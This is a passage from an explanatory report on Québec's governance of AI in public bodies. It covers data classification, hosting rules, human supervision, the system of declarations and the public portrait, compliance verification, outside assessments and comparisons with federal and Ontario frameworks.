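Before deployment, the public body must know which government data the system will use and classify it under the government's security model. It must also restrict the system to data that is authorised and necessary for each use. For example, an assistant that answers questions about parking permits does not need access to medical notes, even if they are on the same server as the permit records.

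The guide matches the classes of data with three kinds of system:

| Class of data | Public generative system | "Sovereign" closed system | Closed government system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclassified (public) | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| Protected A (restricted distribution) | Forbidden | Permitted | Permitted |
| Protected B (confidential) | Forbidden | Permitted | Permitted |
| Protected C (secret or top secret) | Forbidden | Forbidden | The only kind permitted |

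If the body in the example classifies the requests as Protected B, it needs a closed system. A paid consumer version of ChatGPT would not qualify, because the definition of a public generative system includes paid versions. A closed system needs contractual and technical guarantees about how the supplier uses and keeps the data and whether the supplier can train models on it.

The guide states these rules twice, first among its recommendations and then as something a body must ensure. The first version is inconsistent, because it bans Protected C data from all closed systems and then requires a closed government system for it. The table above follows the second version. The ban on putting confidential information into public systems is compulsory whatever the guide's status, because the instruction contains it too.

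The instruction also favours open models where a body needs to trace and reproduce results, notably in services to citizens that use confidential data. It supplies the definition missing from the Statement, but the definition is loose. At least some components, such as the code, final parameters or documentation, must be publicly accessible under suitable licences, so a model can qualify even if its developer doesn't publish the training data.

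### Where the data can be hosted

The three documents give different answers on hosting.

| Document | Location | When it applies | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement, principle 12 | Québec, with a supplier from Québec or elsewhere in Canada | Choice of any AI system | Binding, but only "when possible" |
| Instruction, article 9 | Québec or elsewhere in Canada, with a Québec or other Canadian supplier | Generative systems using confidential information | Binding, but only "when possible" |
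| Guide | Québec, or a jurisdiction whose data protection law is equivalent or stronger | Data used by generative systems | Worded as a duty, but not binding in itself; exceptions need a documented reason |

The body might find a good Canadian supplier with a data centre in Toronto. The instruction allows that location, but the Statement gives preference to Québec. Under the guide, Toronto qualifies only if the law there protects data at least as well as Québec's. A data centre in France might meet the guide's test, but neither binding document gives preference to France.

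The safest course is for the public body to follow the Statement's preference and look first for a solution hosted in Québec, then elsewhere in Canada, recording why it rejected each closer option. If it chooses a solution hosted outside Canada, it also needs to compare the laws and justify its choice in writing. The assessment that the privacy act requires for such transfers could cover much of this.

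### Staff, permitted uses and supervision

The public body must make training available to employees before it deploys the system they will use. The training must include at least the ministry's courses on the subject. The guide lists an introduction to AI in public administration, a course on the risks and possibilities of generative AI, and one on marking government data. For the citizens' service, staff would also need practice in spotting answers that sound confident but are wrong.

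A public body's internal guidelines must list authorised, restricted and forbidden uses. For public generative systems, the body must name the permitted tools and define their uses, and everything else is forbidden. The guide's examples of acceptable uses include translating public text and getting help with anonymised code. A body can also ban these systems entirely.

Qualified staff must supervise each system in proportion to its autonomy and the possible effect of its decisions. "Automating requests" is therefore too vague to describe a use case, because drafting a reply for a clerk, sending the reply without a clerk and refusing a benefit need different levels of supervision. The public body should assess them separately.

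The guide is inconsistent about what that control must include. One table marks human validation before critical actions, an emergency stop and real-time monitoring as mandatory, but a later list marks the same three measures as "recommended". The instruction requires proportionate supervision but doesn't name any of these measures, while the Statement requires some means of validating, intervening in or stopping a system.

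A body could reasonably go without an emergency stop for a tool that suggests memo titles, but it should treat all three measures as mandatory for a system that writes to citizens about their rights. The burden is modest compared with the harm from hundreds of wrong letters, and a body that relied on the later list would have to explain why it had ignored the earlier table.

### Monitoring after release

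The body must analyse the system's effects before and after deployment, check its performance periodically and look for misuse. The guide adds a way for users to report errors, monitoring for unusual queries and a fallback plan in case the system fails. In the example, clerks could report wrong answers to the responsible unit, which would correct the sources and update the risk analysis. The body should retest the system with each new version of the underlying model, even if the supplier describes it as an improvement.

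Suppliers sometimes add a generative assistant to software that a body already uses. During the suspension, bodies had to disable such features until their security unit and privacy officer had given favourable opinions. If they could not disable them, they had to forbid their use. That procedure ended with the suspension, but it is still sensible, because an update can otherwise introduce a system that no one has assessed.

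### Systems that do not generate content

The instruction covers only generative AI, and the guide expressly excludes predictive and recommendation systems, so neither document sets out an equivalent six-step procedure for a model that scores benefit files for audit. Such a model needs a privacy impact assessment only if it involves personal information, which it almost always will.

The AI projects that public bodies had declared by June 2026 already included tools for prediction and decision support, according to L'Écho de Laval. These tools can affect people more than a writing assistant does. The ministry had a practical reason to start with generative tools, since they spread quickly among employees and can expose whatever employees type into them, but that does not make predictive systems less risky.

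Whether the instruction applies also depends more on the technology than on the task. It applies if a public body uses a large language model to read files and write a risk score with reasons, but not if a conventional statistical model produces the same score.

Predictive systems still have to comply with the Statement, information security obligations and, where it applies, the privacy act's rule on automated decisions. Ministerial order 2024-01 of 28 February 2024 also sets requirements for public bodies' use of AI. The ministry cited it as a basis for the 2025 suspension, and its title is not limited to generative AI, so it is worth reading for anyone responsible for a predictive system.

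Such a body would also be wise to follow the instruction voluntarily. Its rules on governance, risk, data, training and supervision need little change, but the tests should compare error rates between groups and check whether accuracy declines as the population changes, rather than look for invented answers.

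## How compliance is checked and what outside observers say

Predictive models fall outside the generative AI instruction, but public bodies must still declare them to the government. Ministerial order 2024-01 of 28 February 2024 requires every public body to tell the chief information officer about any information asset, project or other initiative that uses AI, and to supply the details the officer considers necessary. The Ministère de la Cybersécurité et du Numérique's *Demande d'accès aux documents* (2026), a reply to an access request in January, gave 15 June 2026 as the deadline for declaring upcoming initiatives.

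When the Gouvernement du Québec (2024) announced the order, it said that, in addition to the census, public bodies would have to carry out any recommendation or framework the ministry might issue on AI. The information resources act does not make the ministry's guides compulsory, but this part of the order might, so a body that wants to depart from a guide should read the order's exact wording first.

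### What public bodies declare

The ministry's form for the first round of declarations, due on 15 June 2024, is available from La Financière agricole du Québec, the province's farm insurance and financing agency. The form's 13 numbered questions cover the system's users, the reason for using AI, the technique, the expected benefits, the estimated cost, the supplier and any personal or sensitive information involved. None covers the Statement's principles, which Caire adopted twelve days after the deadline.

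One question on the form overlaps with principle 5, which covers efficiency, effectiveness and relevance. Public bodies had to explain how AI was essential to solving a problem or would improve a process, in almost the same words as the Statement's illustration of that principle. Under the form's instructions, they also had to explain why another technology would not do. A body that answered properly in 2024 already has part of its evidence for principle 5.

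The form also helps with older decision software, which is hard to classify under the Statement's definition of AI. The form's list of AI techniques includes rule-based systems and mathematical optimisation. The form cannot change the definition, but a public body that declared such software as AI would struggle to argue later that the Statement does not cover it.

### What the public can see

Part of this information goes into the Ministry of Cybersecurity and Digital Affairs' *Public portrait of the uses of AI in the Quebec public administration*, a dataset on the open data site Données Québec. Each entry has six fields: the name of the system or project, its category, the public body responsible, the ministerial portfolio, the benefits and the status. For security reasons, the ministry leaves out cybersecurity projects and replaces the commercial names of products and suppliers with generic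 ones.

| Information | In the 2024 declaration form | In the public portrait |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the system or project | Yes | Yes |
| Benefits | Yes | Yes |
| Why AI is needed | Yes | No |
| Whether the system is generative | Yes | No |
| Whether it uses personal or sensitive information | Yes | No |
| Estimated cost | Yes | No |
| Supplier and product | Yes | Generic names only |
| Tests for bias, notice to the public, human supervision | No | No |

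The portrait shows that a system exists and which body to ask about it, but not whether the system complies with any of the twelve principles. The generic names make digital sovereignty especially hard to check, because a reader cannot tell whether the supplier is from Québec or abroad. Hiding product names makes an attacker's work harder, but that argument is much weaker for hiding the yes-or-no answers on generative AI and personal information.

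In *AI in Quebec's Public Administration*, the economist Ulrich Djidonou counted 168 projects from 65 bodies in the 2024 portrait and 258 from 82 bodies in the 2025 one. In 2025, 132 projects were in production, 115 were in development, and the responsible body could not confirm the status of the other 11. "In production" includes systems that a body is still deploying, so fewer than 132 could be in everyday use.

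The 54% increase doesn't reliably measure how fast AI is spreading. Djidonou attributes a new group of 27 image-processing projects to the arrival of the health network, and hospitals may have been using some of those tools before they declared them. He also counts 58 new organisations in 2025. If that is right, only 24 of the 65 bodies from 2024 were still listed a year later. The other 41 may have ended their projects, merged or changed their names. Anyone following a particular system from year to year can check its entry in both files.

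Jonathan Kelly, the assistant deputy minister responsible for AI, told La Presse Canadienne that 156 public bodies had declared at least 434 projects by June 2026, L'Écho de Laval reported in August. The published portrait leaves out some declared projects, so the difference between its 258 and Kelly's 434 is not simply a year's growth. Because bodies report on themselves, one that is missing from the list may have no AI or may have failed to declare it.

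The January access request shows how little the portrait helps with a specific question. It asked for a list, by institution, of digital and AI projects supporting nursing and cardiorespiratory care. The ministry declined for the time being and referred the requester to the portrait, including data it had yet to publish. It also said it had no document on the last part of the request, which covered AI deployed in the health network and any policy directions for it. Taken literally, this answer is hard to reconcile with the declarations from health bodies. The ministry probably took the question to be about policy directions and meant that it had none specific to health.

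### Verification under article 22.2

The 2024 order, published by the Gazette officielle du Québec, states that compliance with the Statement may be verified under the first paragraph of article 22.2 of the information resources act. That provision is in the order itself, so it remained when Bélanger replaced the annex in 2025. Verification is optional, and the order sets no schedule or criteria for it. Nor does the order require anyone to publish the results, so a lack of published results on AI would not show whether the ministry had ever verified a public body. An access request is the most direct way to find out. Because the ministry is being dismantled, a public body that receives a verification notice should check the signatory's authority, as it should for a new instruction.

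The ministry is also an awkward choice of examiner. It wrote the Statement and collects the declarations. Its digital centre is tasked with speeding up AI adoption within the ministry, according to an internal note in the Ministère de la Cybersécurité et du Numérique's *Demande d'accès aux documents* (2026), released in July. Officials who know the technology well can be good reviewers, but they have less reason than an outside auditor to publicise failures.

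Some principles get more regular attention than others. Article 12.6 of the act, as it stood in June 2022, makes the government's chief of information security responsible for monitoring how public bodies meet their security obligations, evaluating their measures and reporting to the minister (Éditeur officiel du Québec, *Gouvernance et gestion des ressources informationnelles*, 2022). Another official controls the quality of government data, which is relevant to reliability. The same chapters provide for no comparable official for explainability, inclusion or human supervision.

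Article 13 requires each public body to draw up an information resources strategy that respects the minister's orientations, including the Statement, and covers the body's risk management. Article 14 requires the body to make this strategy available to the chief information officer. A reviewer can therefore also check compliance by comparing the strategy with the body's AI file. If the body runs several AI systems and its strategy doesn't mention the risks, the reviewer has good reason to look further.

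The act sets much stricter rules for sharing data. The government can designate a public body as an "official source", which collects government data and passes it to other bodies. Before handling personal information, an official source must send a privacy impact assessment to the privacy regulator and get its governance rules approved, and it must resubmit those rules every two years. It also sends the regulator an annual report, which it publishes. Some contractors that receive this information must undergo an external audit. The Statement imposes nothing similar on the AI systems it covers, though the same safeguards could reasonably apply to high-risk systems.

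### Projects that the ministry set aside

In July 2026, L'Écho de Laval (2026) carried a La Presse Canadienne report that Québec had abandoned several automation and AI projects, including a chatbot for the government's main website, Québec.ca. The story drew on the internal note about three pilots that Caire had announced in February 2024. Officials decided not to launch one of them, the chatbot for the Données Québec portal. The other two were meant to automate supplier invoice checks and civil servants' enrolment in group insurance.

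The two automation pilots ran into ordinary administrative problems. Teams had trouble getting access to data, the staff who knew the work had little time, and at least one of the processes was too poorly organised to automate. Reading PDFs required an expensive extra module. The ministry lacked the expertise to find alternatives and could not offer enough technical support for a full launch. The pilots used Power Automate, a Microsoft tool for simple office workflows, so these results are better evidence of the ministry's readiness than of AI's capabilities.

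Interest in chatbots was nonetheless strong. The June 2024 declarations included 37 chatbots or virtual assistants in development across the public service. The note described plans for a basic version of a Québec.ca chatbot by June 2026 and a first full version that December. Kelly later confirmed that the government had dropped the launch. He told La Presse Canadienne that the 2024 trial's error rate was too high and the technology was not mature enough for the public.

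Kelly's overall account is more positive than the July headline. He said Québec was "in action" on AI and that assistants for the public could follow the internal ones once the technology was mature. He gave no timetable and said each ministry or public body would decide when its own assistants were ready, which leaves the body that wants to launch a tool to judge whether it is reliable.

The reliability principle calls for holding back an error-prone chatbot. But the released parts of the note, which is dated five months after the Statement's first edition, never mention the Statement. They record a privacy risk assessment and a preliminary security analysis for the automation pilots, and technical and supply problems for the chatbot. The ministry seems to have made a sensible decision without documenting whether it met the ministry's own principles, although the redacted passages might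 contain more. The public learned of the note 20 months after officials wrote it, and only after an access request.

### Outside assessments

Two of the main outside documents predate the Statement. The Conseil de l'innovation du Québec, which advises the government on innovation, published *Prêt pour l'IA* in February 2024. *Prêt pour l'IA* called for a framework law on AI and a public register of the AI systems that the public administration deploys. The government replied within the month by making declarations compulsory and creating a centre of expertise. Luc Sirois, the head of the Conseil, praised the response.

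The portrait partly meets the call for a register. The Statement takes its authority from a minister's signature and binds only public bodies, so it is not the framework law the Conseil wanted. A law would be harder to withdraw and could create rights for citizens, but it would take longer to pass and amend.

The Syndicat de la fonction publique et parapublique du Québec, a union of about 43,000 public employees, assessed the declaration system in April 2024. SFPQ's *Considérations sur l'arrêté 2024-01 du ministère de la Cybersécurité et du Numérique* (2024) called compulsory declarations a step forward. It also argued that the government's existing table of IT projects was incomplete, relied on generic jargon and focused on cost and schedule overruns. The union made several recommendations that readers can compare with what followed:

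| The union's recommendation | What followed |
|---|---|
| Publish everything that bodies declare, in a register | A portrait with six fields |
| Include details of all subcontracting | Generic supplier names in the portrait |
| Declare an analysis of each system's risks and expected effects | Compulsory risk analysis for generative systems since December 2025, but no publication in the portrait |
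| Adopt a framework with all the principles of the Montréal Declaration | The Statement, with its own list of principles |
| Require digital services to complement other ways of obtaining a service | A duty to avoid causing a digital divide |

The union also wanted declarations twice a year, publication of source code, and the same duties for state enterprises. Publishing code could create security problems and might be impossible for a commercial product. A risk summary would be easier to publish and more useful to most readers. The union has an interest in protecting its members' jobs, but anyone can check its complaints about missing information against the portrait.

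The union also proposed an observatory of unions, independent experts and service users to follow the introduction of AI, and meetings about AI's effects on jobs. A Gouvernement du Québec summary of its AI measures includes a training strategy and further analysis of the jobs AI is likely to change. These measures address some of the union's concerns but keep the analysis inside the government. The union asked for a written reply to its opinion within 30 days and complained that the ministry had not answered some earlier messages.

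BLG's comparison of the first edition with the Montréal Declaration is relevant to the union's recommendation because the Declaration has separate principles for solidarity and democratic participation, which the Statement lacks. The office of Québec's chief scientist has turned the Statement into six questions for public office holders. Ministers and board members can use these to question a project team, but they provide no way to check whether the answers are true.

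More recent outside work, including the privacy regulator's 2026 recommendation on algorithmic impact analysis and the Obvia brief by Nantel and colleagues, focuses on how to improve the rules. None of these documents reports a test of whether a sample of public bodies follows the twelve principles, and independent evaluation of compliance is scarce. Québec's auditor general would be well placed to run such a test because the office can examine how public bodies manage their resources. The ombudsman can investigate individual complaints about ministries and many agencies, which could reveal a bad system but not how common the problem is.

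### Federal and Ontario comparisons

Canada's federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making sets risk tiers, which Québec's text does not. Before putting a system into production, a federal department completes a standard questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which assigns the system one of four impact levels. Higher levels bring stricter requirements, such as those for outside review and human involvement, and the department must publish the results. Outsiders can therefore compare departments' answers to the same questions. In Québec, they would first have to obtain each body's file and then judge its reasoning without a common scale.

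One weakness of questionnaires is that departments supply the answers, and a team can underestimate the impact of its own system. But publishing the answers gives journalists and affected people specific claims to challenge.

Québec's Statement covers more uses of AI than the federal directive, which concerns systems that make or support administrative decisions. The Government of Canada's *AI Strategy for the Federal Public Service 2025-2027* describes a tool that transcribes and summarises parliamentary committee meetings. Such a tool would normally fall outside the directive because it does not help decide anyone's case, but a Québec ministry using it would have to apply all twelve principles, in proportion to the risk. The Statement also binds hospitals, schools and universities, and has principles on sustainability and digital sovereignty.

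Ontario's January 2026 principles come from the province's privacy and human rights commissions, which are independent of the ministries that use AI. They treat privacy and human rights as separate principles, whereas the Statement puts both under respect for persons and the rule of law. The Ontario principles are guidance, so they lack the legal force that article 5.1 gives the Statement, and they have no separate principle on digital sovereignty. A Québec body could still use them to check whether its file covers discrimination in enough detail, especially for a predictive system that affects people's benefits or services.
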